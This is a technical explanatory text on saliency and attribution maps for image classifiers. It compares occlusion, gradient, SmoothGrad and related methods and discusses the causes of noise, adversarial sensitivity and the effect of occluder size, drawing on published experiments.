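If an image is N pixels wide, the square w pixels wide and the step v pixels, the square has (N − w)/v + 1 positions along one side, rounded down. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026) gives this formula for one-dimensional signals. Squaring the result gives the total number of positions on a square image. A 32-pixel square moved in steps of 8 over a 224-pixel image has (224 − 32)/8 + 1 = 25 positions per side, so the map takes 25 × 25 = 625 forward passes, plus one for the uncovered image. That is about an eightieth of the 50,176 passes needed to cover each pixel separately.

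Published examples fall between these figures. Agarwal and Nguyen considered a dense scan too slow, so they moved a 29-pixel square in steps of 3, which produces a 66 × 66 map in 4,356 passes. Zhou and colleagues used 11-pixel squares, also in steps of 3, to find which area of the image a single unit responds to. For a 224-pixel image, the formula gives 72 × 72 = 5,184 passes, close to the "about 5000" they report.

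The step affects the number of passes more than the size of the square does. Halving the step from 8 to 4 pixels raises the number of passes from 625 to 2,401, while doubling the width of the square to 64 pixels lowers it only to 441. The passes are independent, so a computer can process many covered images together. At 1,000 images per second, 625 passes take about 0.6 seconds. The number of passes matters more when each explanation needs many maps. The 2026 paper on power signals computes a map for each of 100 sampled versions of a model to estimate how uncertain the map is. That takes 7,400 passes for a signal of only 640 values.

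### The blur from overlapping positions

When a 32-pixel square moves 8 pixels at a time, neighbouring positions share three quarters of their area, so their scores tend to be similar even if the classifier depends on very small details.

Suppose that a single pixel near the middle of the image is responsible for the whole effect. The square covers it at four horizontal and four vertical positions, so the full drop in probability occurs at 4 × 4 = 16 positions. If each score fills an 8 by 8 tile at the centre of its square, the pixel appears on the map as a 32 by 32 pixel area. A second such pixel 24 pixels to the right would produce another area of the same size, and the two would merge into one 56 pixels wide. If the second pixel were 40 pixels to the right, a gap of one tile would separate the two areas.

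The spread is smaller at the borders. Only one position of the square covers a corner pixel, so the same effect there would fill a single tile. Enlarging the map to the size of the photograph usually smooths it further, as in Agarwal and Nguyen's work, where interpolation fills in the values between the measured positions. Part of the smoothness of an occlusion map therefore comes from how the experimenter moves the square and draws the result. A broad area on the map may mean that the classifier uses a broad region of the photograph, but it can also come from a detail much smaller than the square.

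## Why gradient maps look noisy: experiments on the causes

An occlusion map made by sliding a grey square in small steps is smooth whatever the classifier does, because the square's positions overlap. A gradient map has no such smoothing and usually looks like scattered dots. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) shows a typical example for a network's "gazelle" score. Some bright pixels match, though only roughly, the parts of the picture a person would pick out, but others are spread across the frame for no visible reason.

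Researchers have proposed at least five explanations. The dots in a gradient map may be accurate because the network really does depend on scattered pixels. The gradient may change so sharply over tiny distances that its value at any one image is almost arbitrary. The network may let through features that are irrelevant to the class. Pooling layers may add a pattern to the gradient as it passes back to the pixels. Or the random choices made in training may still be visible in the map. The first explanation can be true alongside any of the others, which are also compatible with one another. For example, if random choices in training made a network sensitive to a pixel in the sky, a dot at that pixel is accurate.

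How much speckle a reader sees in a gradient map also depends partly on the colour scale. A few pixels usually have far larger gradients than the others, so Smilkov and colleagues cap the values at the 99th percentile before converting them to colours. Without the cap, a map may come out almost entirely black.

### Following one pixel along an invisible change

Smilkov and colleagues tested the second explanation on a single pixel. They drew one sample of random noise from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01, and added it to a photograph in small steps. At each step they computed the gradient entries for the pixel's red, green and blue values and divided them by the largest entry in the whole gradient. These ratios changed a great deal along the way, even though a person cannot tell the first image from the last and the network classified every image correctly.

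A piecewise linear network should produce noisy gradient maps, because its slope jumps whenever a unit switches on or off and ordinary training does not reward keeping the slope steady. A pixel's brightness in the map therefore depends partly on chance, since a photograph that looks identical could have given a different value.

The proposed remedy, SmoothGrad, is to average the gradient over many noisy copies of the image. If g(x) is the gradient at image x, then

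SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · [g(x + e1) + g(x + e2) + … + g(x + en)],

where each e is a fresh set of random changes with standard deviation σ. Suppose that in four noisy copies a background pixel has the gradients 5, −4, −3 and 2, and a pixel on the animal's face has 3, 2, 4 and 3. In the first copy the background pixel is the brighter of the two. Over all four it averages 0 and the face pixel averages 3. The signs are essential here: averaging absolute values would give the background pixel 3.5 and leave it brighter.

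Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values gave the best-looking maps, and that using more than about 50 copies made little visible difference. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, still use 10 per cent noise and 50 copies.

The evidence that SmoothGrad improves the maps is visual. Smilkov and colleagues looked at a random sample of 200 images and judged its maps more coherent than those of the plain gradient or integrated gradients, but they had no correct maps to compare with. The improvement was largest for objects on a uniform background, and they could not explain why. They call their account of the noise a conjecture and allow that the averaging might work for another reason, such as random noise affecting some textures more than others.

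If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the noise used for averaging is ten to twenty times as strong as the noise in the one-pixel test, enough for a person to see it as grain. The test shows that the gradient is unstable under changes too small to see. That is a good reason to average over such small changes, but it gives less reason to average over visible ones.

### The gradient of a blurred network

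What the average describes is clearer from its mathematics. In *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024) derive SmoothGrad as the gradient of a blurred version of the network. Averaging and differentiation can trade places, so with enough copies the average of the gradients equals the gradient of

S̄(x) = the average class score over noisy copies of x.

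A SmoothGrad map is thus an accurate gradient of a blurred version of the score. Take a score S(x) = x + 0.001·sin(10,000·x), which has the same kind of fast ripple that Srinivas and Fleuret used. Its slope swings between −9 and 11, although the score stays within 0.001 of a straight line. With noise of σ = 0.01, SmoothGrad averages over many ripples and returns a slope of 1. This is the right slope for predicting the effect of changing x by 0.1. Predicting the effect of a 0.00001 change requires the original slope, because the smoothed one could even have the wrong sign. Zhou and colleagues caution that a smoothed gradient is not guaranteed to represent the original faithfully.

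Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, point out that adding noise to a nearly white pixel often produces a value brighter than white, which no photograph contains. At the 20 per cent noise level, a pixel in the middle of the valid range falls outside it in about 1 per cent of the noisy copies, while a pixel at either end does so in about half of them. Across 1,000 ImageNet photographs with 50 copies each, 12.62 per cent of the sampled pixel values were out of range, and every photograph was affected. The network's gradients at these inputs count as much in the average as any others.

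AdaptGrad, an alternative to SmoothGrad, sets the noise level separately for each pixel value, in proportion to the value's distance from the nearer end of the allowed range, so that few noisy samples fall outside that range. On the network VGG16, AdaptGrad maps scored 0.561 on sparseness, a measure of how distinct a map's highlights are. SmoothGrad maps scored 0.533, slightly worse than the plain gradient's 0.542.

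The comparison does not isolate the effect of invalid pixel values, because AdaptGrad also uses weaker noise, which could itself make the maps sharper. If brightness values are spread evenly over the range, its noise averages about 11 per cent of the range instead of 20, and a pure black or white pixel gets none. According to the paper, weaker noise may also leave more of the original speckle in place. The higher sparseness score does not mean that the map describes the network better, because sparseness is a property of the picture.

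### A corner with nothing to learn from

In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) complain that others had built a series of methods on explanations of the noise that nobody had tested rigorously. They first tested the idea that the noise accurately reflects the network. They reasoned that if it does, a region that cannot help with the task should stay dark in the map.

To create such a region, they used CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. They replaced the upper left corner of every training image with a 10 by 10 square of random pixel values, about a tenth of the picture, and trained a convolutional network on the result. Its accuracy hardly changed. They then checked the gradient inside the square, ignoring its outer edge, where the first layer's 3 by 3 filters also take in pixels outside the square. The gradient was consistently nonzero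 across the test images.

Kim and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can be untruthful. Whether that follows depends on what the map is meant to show. The corner carries no information about the class, so a map of useful pixels should leave it dark. But the gradient only shows how small changes affect the score, and a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere. A filter that responds to an edge on a truck also responds to an edge in the corner. Changing the corner slightly would then change the score, so a gradient of zero there would be wrong. When Kim and colleagues measured the total attribution in the corner for several methods, they used the same random square in every image. This made training even less likely to teach the network to ignore the square, because a square that never varies cannot cause mistakes for training to correct.

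The experiment is stronger evidence for their own explanation, that networks do not filter out irrelevant features during the forward pass. In a ReLU network, the gradient can reach a pixel only through units whose output is above zero. If background features keep units above zero in every layer, the background gets a gradient.

A second experiment tested whether background features matter less to the decision than object features. Kim and colleagues outlined the object in 100 correctly classified images, ten from each class. They then blanked out the network's internal responses in either the object or the background, a few at a time and in random order. After each step they recorded the class's score minus the highest score of any other class, a difference that doesn't change if the same function is added to every score. Blanking out the object's responses reduced the difference much more.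 Yet in the internal responses they inspected, object and background features seemed about equally likely to survive from layer to layer. Their explanation depends on this observation, but they judged it by eye and left measuring it to later work.

They also traced the gradient backwards through Inception v4, a larger network. In a photograph of a lighter on a plain background, the background's gradient was weak in the late layers and grew stronger towards the pixels. They attributed this to repeated multiplication, which compounds small errors. For example, a factor of 1.2 per layer grows to 38 over twenty layers. But multiplication alone would amplify the object's gradient just as much, so it doesn't explain why the background's gradient grows relative to the object's.

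RectGrad changes the backward pass through each ReLU. It passes a gradient back only if the unit's value multiplied by that gradient exceeds a threshold. It sets the threshold separately for each layer, usually so that only the top 2 per cent of units exceed it. The resulting maps are much cleaner and put far less weight on the random corner than maps from most other methods. Applying a single threshold to a finished gradient map did not have the same effect.

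But how clean a map looks depends partly on how high the threshold is set. For photographs of a cabbage butterfly, the maps included flowers and grass when the threshold let through the top 10 to 20 per cent of units, but showed mainly the spots on the wing when it let through fewer than 5 per cent. The network was the same in both cases, so the user's choice of threshold determines how much of its calculation is treated as noise.

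Another test by Kim and colleagues bears on whether the brightest dots carry useful information. They replaced the pixels that a map ranked highest with a constant, trained new networks on the altered images and measured their accuracy, with lower accuracy indicating a better ranking. Averaged over several amounts of removal, accuracy was 0.557 with the plain gradient's ranking, 0.556 with a random one, 0.554 with SmoothGrad's and 0.539 with RectGrad's. The new networks therefore did about as well without the gradient's brightest pixels as without randomly chosen ones. But neighbouring pixels in a photograph are similar, so removing scattered dots leaves much of the same information next to each hole. A retrained network can use that information even if the original network relied on the dots.

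### The pattern that pooling adds

The fourth explanation concerns the route the gradient takes. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) measured the speckle by breaking each attribution method's maps down into spatial frequencies and averaging the results over 1,000 images. Low frequencies are broad light and dark areas, and the highest frequency is an alternation from one pixel to the next. Methods based on the full gradient had much more power at high frequencies than methods that only compare outputs, such as occlusion.

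This comparison alone proves little, because occlusion with a large square cannot reveal alternation between neighbouring pixels even if the network depends on it. Measuring the gradient at each layer of ResNet50, a 50-layer convolutional network, is more informative. The high-frequency content jumped each time the gradient passed back through a max-pooling layer and changed little elsewhere.

The jumps come from how pooling layers pass the gradient backward. Max-pooling sends the whole gradient to the largest input, so a gradient of 4 that reaches a 2 by 2 block becomes one 4 and three zeros. Average-pooling would split the same gradient evenly into four 1s. Over the whole grid, max-pooling produces something like a checkerboard, and each further pooling layer on the way back to the input adds a finer one.

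To test this, Muzellec and colleagues ran the same analysis on an untrained ResNet50 with random weights and found a similar pattern. This part of the speckle therefore does not come from what a network has learned. They also replaced max-pooling with average-pooling, which greatly reduced the high frequencies. In ResNet50 they replaced strided convolutions at the same time, so that test cannot separate the two causes. Strided convolutions are filters that move two pixels at a step, so that neighbouring pixels take part in different numbers of products. Some high-frequency content remained even after both were replaced. VGG16 has no strided convolutions, but it also showed the jumps at the pooling layers, and they shrank when average-pooling replaced max-pooling. VGG16's gradient also contained less high-frequency power when the pooling window moved one pixel at a time instead of two.

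Muzellec and colleagues then tested how much the high frequencies in a gradient help it predict the effect of small changes to the input. They removed these frequencies in stages and used the remaining gradient to approximate the network's output near each image. The filtered gradients did nearly as well as the complete one, and clearly better than a gradient of zeros, one with its entries shuffled or one made of random noise. The researchers infer that the high frequencies are uninformative and can be treated as noise.

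This inference is sound only for some kinds of change. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have gradients of 5 and −3, and smoothing replaces both with their average, 1. If both pixels get brighter by 0.1, the original gradient predicts a rise of 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 in the output, and so does the smoothed one. If the first gets brighter by 0.1 and the second darker by 0.1, the original predicts a rise of 0.8 and the smoothed one predicts no change. So a smoothed gradient can be excellent for changes that affect neighbouring pixels alike, such as changes in lighting, and still fail to predict the effect of the changes to which the network is most sensitive.

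For explaining photographs that may be an acceptable loss. Muzellec and colleagues' method, FORGrad, picks the cut-off that gives the best result for a given network and attribution method on one set of images, and they tested it on a separate set of 1,280. Their main measure was the insertion score minus the deletion score, where higher is better:

| Map, on ResNet50 | Without the filter | With the filter |
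|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 |

Occlusion scored 0.20 on the same measure. A second measure, which covers random sets of pixels and checks whether the network's score falls by as much as the map implies, barely changed for the gradient, going from 0.40 to 0.39. Muzellec and colleagues suspected that this second measure gives speckled maps higher scores, so they tested it on meaningless maps. Randomly scattered dots scored 0.31 and randomly placed smooth blobs scored 0.14. Both scored close to zero on the main measure, so smoothness alone does not explain the gains there.

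The filter also removes fine detail. One example map looked best at a cut-off of 10, on a scale where 224 leaves the gradient unchanged. At that setting, at most about ten cycles of light and dark fit across the image, so the finest is about 22 pixels wide. The map is readable and takes only one backward pass, but it can no longer separate an eye from the fur next to it, and such detail was the main reason for preferring gradients to occlusion with a grey square. The best cut-off also differed between attribution methods on the same network. If the filter removed only a pattern that pooling had added to the gradient, one would expect the best cut-off to depend on the network alone.

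### Thirty networks trained on the same photographs

Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand, in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, examined the role of chance in training, where a network's initial weights and the order of the training photographs are both random. They trained 30 copies of ResNet18, an 18-layer network, on images from ten ImageNet classes at 128 by 128 pixels. The copies differed only in these random choices, and all reached an accuracy between 87.4 and 89.1 per cent.

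In one experiment, researchers computed 30 gradient maps for each image, each from a separately trained network. They defined the signal-to-noise ratio as the overall size of the average map divided by the overall size of the standard deviation around it. A ratio of 1 means that a single network's map typically differs from the average map by an amount as large as the average map itself. For plain gradients, the mean ratio was between 0.44 and 0.59 across two datasets and three architectures, so most of what a single map shows is specific to one training run.

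| Method (ten ImageNet classes) | VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| SmoothGrad with integrated gradients | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| LIME | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 1.37 | 2.36 | 3.17 |

SmoothGrad improves the ratio only a little. It averages a network's maps over nearby images, which cannot remove patterns specific to that network that appear in all of those maps. LIME scores whole segments, but this does not remove the variation either. Its ratio is still only about 1, though some of its variation may come from its random sampling. Woerl and colleagues show photographs for which two networks' maps highlight almost entirely different areas, but they hand-picked these examples for their large differences.

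In a control experiment, all the copies started with the same random weights, and only the other random choices in training varied. The ratio rose from 0.69 to 0.83. If the average map is equally strong in both cases, about 70 per cent of the variance remained, so the starting weights account for less than half of what the paper calls initialisation noise.

Other experiments varied the architecture. On small pictures of clothing, wider networks had more consistent gradients and deeper ones had less consistent gradients. Adding ReLU or max-pooling reduced the ratio sharply. One might suspect the sharp corner in ReLU, as Smilkov and colleagues did, but the VGG19 in the table used a smooth function with a similar shape and did no better than ResNet18. The corner is therefore not needed for this kind of variation. (It may still contribute to the jumps that Smilkov and colleagues found inside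 a single network, which is a different kind.)

Averaging the maps of many networks cancels much of the variation. The ratio grows with the square root of the number of networks, so averaging 30 raises it about 5.5-fold and averaging 50 about 7-fold. For ResNet18, averaging 30 networks raises the ratio from 0.59 to about 3.2, but requires training all 30.

Whether the averaged map is a better explanation depends on what a person wants to explain. Woerl and colleagues have in mind a scientist who trains a classifier on tissue samples to learn which features predict a tumour's growth. For that purpose, anything specific to one network gets in the way. But someone deciding whether to trust a particular network needs to see that network's quirks. Woerl and colleagues say explicitly that variation does not make a map wrong.

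Equally good networks can have different gradients. For example, if two neighbouring pixels, A and B, have the same value in every training photograph, one network may learn the score 2·A, another 2·B, and a third 5·A − 3·B. All three give the same answer whenever A equals B, so they fit the training data equally well, and chance decides which one training produces. Their gradients are (2, 0), (0, 2) and (5, −3), and each is exactly right for its own network. If training is as likely to favour A as B, the average over many such networks approaches (1, 1), which is a smooth map.

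### Speckle in vision transformers

Most of these experiments used convolutional networks, and their results only partly apply to transformers. Muzellec and colleagues found that their filter helped a vision transformer less, which they attribute to its lack of max-pooling. Transformer gradients are also noisy, but they often show a regular grid that matches the square patches the model cuts the image into.

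In a preprint of February 2026, *DAVE*, Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues trace part of the remaining noise to attention. A transformer layer multiplies its input by weights that themselves depend on the input. In one dimension, such a layer is f(x) = a(x)·x, and its slope has two parts:

f′(x) = a(x) + a′(x)·x.

The first part is the weight that the layer applies to this input, which Wróbel and colleagues call the effective transformation. The second part, the operator variation, reflects how the weight would change if the input changed, and it can be much larger than the first. For example, if a layer multiplies its input x by the weight a(x) = 1 + 0.01·sin(1,000·x), the weight always stays between 0.99 and 1.01, but near x = 1 the slope of the output swings between about −9 and 11.

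DAVE drops the second part in every layer by treating the attention weights and similar factors as constants in the backward pass. This doesn't remove the grid, so the method also rotates the image by a random angle of up to 20 degrees, adds a little noise, computes the map and rotates the map back. It averages 50 such maps. Because the grid doesn't turn with the image, rotating the maps back leaves it at a different angle in each one, and averaging blurs it away while the object stays aligned. Finally, DAVE multiplies the average by the image's pixel values.

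Wróbel and colleagues compared the methods by the share of the attribution that falls inside a box drawn around the object. On the standard ViT-B/16 model, the share was 55 per cent for the gradient multiplied by the input, 56 per cent for SmoothGrad and 79 per cent for DAVE. An older method designed for transformers did slightly better than DAVE on this model, at 81 per cent. On another transformer, DeiT-B, the share was 63 per cent without smoothing, 61 per cent with SmoothGrad and 82 per cent with DAVE. Adding noise to the pixels, as SmoothGrad does, is the standard way to reduce speckle in convolutional networks, but it made little difference on these two transformers.

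People choose the boxes around objects, so a method that hid the background would get the same scores even if the classifier relied on that background. Wróbel and colleagues also ran a test without boxes, in which they removed pixels in order from the lowest-ranked to the highest. The probability of the class fell least with DAVE's ranking. This is better evidence than the box scores that the discarded speckle contributed little to the prediction. The speckle is still a correct part of the gradient, however. Changing the image also changes the attention weights, an effect that DAVE leaves out, so the full gradient better predicts what a very small change will do.

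### Adversarial perturbations

Adversarial perturbations are the main reason not to dismiss a noisy gradient map as false, even though its dots look meaningless. These perturbations are changes to an image that are too slight for a person to notice but make a network give a different answer. A standard way to find them is to follow the gradient.

Kim and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method, which constructs adversarial examples, to test whether attribution maps respond to a change of class. The method shifts every input dimension by the same small amount, here 0.01, using the sign of its gradient entry to pick the direction that makes the correct class less likely. The altered images looked the same as the originals, but the network assigned them to a different class. Smilkov and colleagues note that others had already used the few unusually large gradient entries to construct adversarial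 examples.

Such tiny changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. Suppose each of the 150,528 entries of a gradient has a size of 0.01. An attacker who moves every input value by 0.01 in the direction of its gradient's sign raises the score by 0.01 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 15, as long as the linear approximation holds. Random changes of the same size almost never line up with the gradient, so their effects mostly cancel and typically total only about 0.04. This is why the network in the one-pixel test could classify every image on the path correctly while its gradient fluctuated.

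The signs that look random on a gradient map correctly show which way to change each pixel to raise the score. In the example of two neighbouring pixels, where the score is 5·A − 3·B, raising A by 0.1 and lowering B by 0.1 raises the score by 0.8. A and B always match in ordinary photographs, so this change never occurs there, but anyone who edits the file can make it. A smoothed map with the value 1 at both pixels would hide this weakness, because it implies that the two changes cancel out.

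The attack does not show how much of the effect comes from the speckle, since it also uses the gradient on the object and in the broad low-frequency areas. A more specific test would change only the background, or only the high frequencies that Muzellec and colleagues filter out, and check whether the predicted class still flips.

Networks trained to resist small changes give indirect evidence that the speckle is not purely a fault of the method used to draw the map. Kim and colleagues cite several studies in which networks trained on adversarial examples had much cleaner saliency maps than ordinary ones. Smilkov and colleagues found that adding random noise to the training images also cleaned up the maps, and that combining this with SmoothGrad worked best. In both cases, changing the network's sensitivity reduced the speckle even though the method stayed the same.

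This supports the first explanation in its local sense, that the dots record real sensitivities, many of which arose by chance or from the architecture. It does not support the stronger reading, that scattered pixels produced the answer. A network's output can be sensitive to particular changes in the sky even if the network recognised a gazelle by its horns. In Sundararajan and colleagues' photograph of a camera, for example, the network was sensitive to small changes around the camera but recognised it just as well with parts of those areas blacked out.

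## How the size of the covered region changes the result

Ancona and colleagues covered parts of one photograph with grey squares of several sizes and published a map for each size. Only the larger squares produced maps that focused on the main subject. They attribute this to the network's nonlinearity, which makes the result depend strongly on how many pixels change at once. One photograph is not enough to establish how common the effect is, but a short derivation shows where it comes from and how a region's score relates to the gradient.

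### A region's score as a sum of gradients

Let x be the image, R a region and x′ the same image with every input dimension in R set to its baseline value b. Now move in a straight line from x′ to x. The values outside R are the same in both images, so they stay fixed, while each value i inside R changes by x_i − b_i in total. At any point on the way, the class score S changes at a rate equal to the sum of these changes, each multiplied by its gradient entry at that point. Adding up the rates over the whole path gives the total change:

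S(x) − S(x′) = sum over all i in R of (x_i − b_i) · (average of ∂S/∂x_i along the path from x′ to x).

The left side is the occlusion score of R. The terms on the right are the integrated-gradients scores for a path that starts at x′, the partly covered image, instead of at a fully blank one. Ancona and colleagues give this formula for a single feature, and the same argument applies to a region. The formula also holds for ReLU networks, because their slope jumps only at isolated points on the path.

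A saliency map uses only the gradient at x, the end of this path. Occlusion averages the gradient over the whole path, so it can detect a feature whose slope at x is zero because of saturation. Because the whole region changes together along the path, a pixel's slope there can be very different from its slope when only that pixel changes. However, occlusion gives only the sum of the terms, so a region with terms 5 and −3 gets the same score, 2, as a region with terms 1 and 1.

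Adding up the terms also removes much of the speckle. A square 32 pixels wide contains 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 input dimensions, each contributing one term. Suppose each term has a common part of 1 and a random part of either 10 or −10. The common parts add up to 3,072, while the random parts mostly cancel, typically leaving about 10 × √3,072, or 554. The region's score therefore mostly reflects the common part, even though the random part dominates each term. Neighbouring entries of a real gradient are not independent, so the actual reduction in speckle will differ, but some of the cleaner look of region maps must come from this averaging. The averaging hides information in the same way as smoothing a gradient map.

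### When either part is enough and when both are needed

The joint change matters most when the effects of two inputs depend on each other. Two small functions at the point (1, 1), with a baseline of 0, show the two basic cases:

| | min(1, x1 + x2) | x1·x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Fall in output from covering x1 alone | 0 | 1 |
| Fall in output from covering x2 alone | 0 | 1 |
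| Fall in output from covering both | 1 | 1 |

In the first function, either input is enough for the full output, as when a classifier can recognise a dog by either ear. The second function needs both inputs, as when a classifier gives a high score for "bicycle" only if the image shows two wheels. A region that contains both inputs scores 1 in each case, so the two functions cannot be distinguished by that score. They can be distinguished by the gradient or by occluding each input separately, but the resulting values sum to 0 for the first function and 2 for the second, and neither sum matches the joint effect of 1.

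Integrated gradients does not solve the problem, because it gives both inputs a score of 0.5 in both functions. Along the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the first function has a slope of 1 for each input on the first half and 0 on the second half. In the second function, each slope rises steadily from 0 to 1. The average slope is 0.5 in both functions. The Shapley value, a method from economics that adds inputs in every possible order and averages their effects, also gives 0.5 everywhere. These scores add up to the right total, but they do not show whether one input can replace the other or both are needed.

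In the first case, the occlusion map depends on the size of the square. The map stays blank while the square covers only one ear and shows the full drop once it covers both. In the second case, even a small square that covers one wheel produces the full drop, so a larger square only widens the highlighted area. The first case suggests a possible reason for Ancona and colleagues' result. If the classifier had more than enough evidence for the main subject, small squares would not have hidden enough of it to matter. Large squares do not always solve this, because the parts that can replace each other may be too far apart for one square to cover both.

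### How well single scores predict a joint removal

Ancona and colleagues turned the mismatch between single and joint effects into a test called Sensitivity-n. An attribution has this property for a given n if, for every set of n inputs,

sum of the scores in the set = S(x) − S(x with the whole set at zero).

Occluding one input at a time satisfies sensitivity-n for n = 1 by construction. When n equals the total number of inputs, the only possible set contains all of them, and the property becomes completeness, which integrated gradients satisfies.

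No method that gives each input one score can make the sum of the scores in every set of n inputs equal the fall in output when that set is occluded, for every n, unless the inputs' separate effects add up. The case n = 1 already fixes each score as that input's own occlusion score, so the scores can't be adjusted to fit larger sets. For min(1, x1 + x2), if occlusion changes inputs from 1 to 0, n = 1 requires both scores to be 0, but n = 2 requires them to add up to 1. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels but about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels, and each pair puts a further condition on the same 50,176 scores. Ancona and colleagues state the requirement as linearity of the model, but occlusion scores need only the slightly weaker condition that separate effects add up. The function x1² + x2² is not linear, yet setting both inputs to zero lowers it by the sum of the two separate falls.

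Since exact agreement is not possible, they measured how closely the summed scores follow the fall in the output. For each n, they drew 100 random sets of n inputs from an image and computed the correlation between the two quantities. They averaged the results over 1,000 samples per dataset and increased n from 1 to about 80 per cent of all inputs. The models included small classifiers of handwritten digits, Inception V3 for photographs and two models that classify film reviews as positive or negative.

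For single-input occlusion, the correlation decreased as n grew. In one very shallow text model, all methods kept an almost perfect correlation for nearly every n, which means that each word contributed nearly independently of the others. In Inception V3, by contrast, the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting even the sign of an effect. Ancona and colleagues recommend single-input occlusion for finding the few most important inputs, and integrated gradients or similar methods for effects that involve many inputs together.

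On an image of a handwritten zero, integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle of the digit, and single-pixel occlusion did not. When the experimenters removed pixels in the order of each ranking, the output at first changed faster with the occlusion ranking, but integrated gradients overtook it after about 20 pixels. Their explanation is that no central pixel matters much while the others are still there, but many of them together do, as in the function min(1, x1 + x2).

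However, the images in this example were scaled so that the background was −1 and the strokes were 1, which makes zero a mid-grey. Setting the empty middle to zero therefore drew a grey mark inside the digit, and part of the effect may be a response to that mark.

In the larger experiment, the removed pixels were scattered, so most of their similar neighbours stayed in place, whereas an occluder covers the neighbours too. Single-pixel scores therefore probably predict the effect of a grey square even less well than the effect of removing the same number of scattered pixels, but the experiment did not measure this.

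### How occlusion assigns joint effects

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, describe attribution methods as different ways of dividing the same effects among the inputs. They split a network's output into an effect that each input has alone and an interaction effect for each group of inputs. An interaction effect vanishes as soon as any member of its group takes its baseline value. Their example is a classifier for study rooms:

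S = 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book,

where each variable is 1 if the object is present and 0 if it is absent. With all three present, the score is 5. Covering the book lowers it by 5, and covering the desk or the lamp lowers it by 2 each. These three occlusion scores add up to 9 because the interaction effect of 2 enters each of them in full. The Shapley value divides that effect equally, which gives 3.67 for the book and 0.67 each for the desk and the lamp, 5 in total (apart from rounding).

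For larger occluders, Deng and colleagues prove that a region's score contains the separate effects of all its pixels, plus every interaction that involves at least one of them. A map usually gives every pixel in the region this whole score, so occlusion can credit a pixel with interactions that don't involve it. Suppose a square covers the lamp and a cup that has no influence on the classifier. The square's score is 2, so the cup looks as important as the lamp. Enlarging the square makes this more likely, because a larger square covers more irrelevant pixels and more interactions involve at least one pixel inside it.

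Their derivation uses a Taylor series, which ReLU networks don't have, and they checked their formulas only on polynomials and on a small network with smooth functions. That does not weaken the result about occlusion. They also prove that the interaction effects equal a quantity that anyone can compute from outputs alone, by switching inputs on and off. For two inputs, it is

interaction = S(both present) − S(only x1) − S(only x2) + S(neither).

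The interaction between two inputs, f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0), is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for min(1, x1 + x2) and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for x1·x2. A negative interaction means the inputs provide overlapping evidence, and a positive one means both must be present to have their full effect.

Deng and colleagues then propose three principles for a faithful attribution and apply them to 14 methods. Their verdicts on five of these are:

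| Method | Leaves out almost none of the effects | Gives no credit to uninvolved inputs | Counts each effect exactly once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient multiplied by the input | No | Yes | Yes |
| Occlusion of single pixels | Yes | Yes | No |
| Occlusion of regions | Yes | No | No |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley value | Yes | Yes | Yes |

How much occlusion's two failures matter depends on how people use the scores. The book's score of 5 is exactly how much the output changes when the book disappears. The scores need to add up to the total only if someone wants to divide the output among the objects. Similarly, the cup gets undeserved credit when the map assigns the square's score of 2 to its individual pixels, but that score is correct for the square as a whole.

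Passing all three tests is not enough either, as Deng and colleagues point out. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value both pass, yet they give 0.5 to every input in both functions of the earlier table, so they cannot tell the two functions apart, while single occlusions can.

### Size as a setting that the user chooses

In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) tested how much attribution maps depend on settings that users often choose by habit or trial and error. For occlusion, they made two artificial 224-by-224-pixel images, each showing a tennis ball on an empty background. One ball was 19 pixels across and the other 84. They then slid a covering square across both images, using squares 5, 17, 29, 41 and 53 pixels wide.

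For the large ball, the maps made with the three smallest squares were blank. Even a 29-pixel square hides only about 15 per cent of that ball, and the rest was evidently enough for the classifier. A map can therefore be blank even when the classifier uses the object.

As the square got larger, the highlighted area for the small ball grew until that area was larger than the ball. The cause is again the blur from overlapping positions. With steps of one pixel, a 53-pixel square would highlight an area between 35 and 71 pixels wide, depending on how much of the ball must be visible for the classifier to recognize it.

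No size in the experiment suited both images. To choose a good size, a user would need to know roughly how large the relevant evidence is, which is part of what the map is supposed to show.

Bansal and colleagues then used 1,735 ImageNet photographs and four classifiers: GoogLeNet, the 50-layer ResNet, and a version of each trained to resist very small changes to the image, which they call robust. They compared the occlusion map made with a 29-pixel square with the maps made with the other four sizes. For all four classifiers, the maps changed a great deal with the size of the square. They changed more than SmoothGrad maps did when the number of noisy copies varied.

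Changing the square's width by one pixel had a subtler effect. Maps from squares 52, 53 and 54 pixels wide were almost identical on a standard measure of image similarity. But when the researchers used the maps to locate the object in each photograph, the error varied with the square's size, with a standard deviation of roughly 10 per cent of its average for the two ordinary classifiers. Some of this variation may come from how they drew the maps. With their step of 3 pixels, a 53-pixel square has 58 positions per side and a 54-pixel square has 57, so stretching both grids to the size of the photograph puts the same effect in slightly different places.

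Averages over the whole dataset did not reflect how much the maps of individual photographs changed. A published average can thus be stable even though the explanation of a particular photograph depends on the size of the covered region, so the average is of little use to someone who wants to know why a network misclassified one X-ray.

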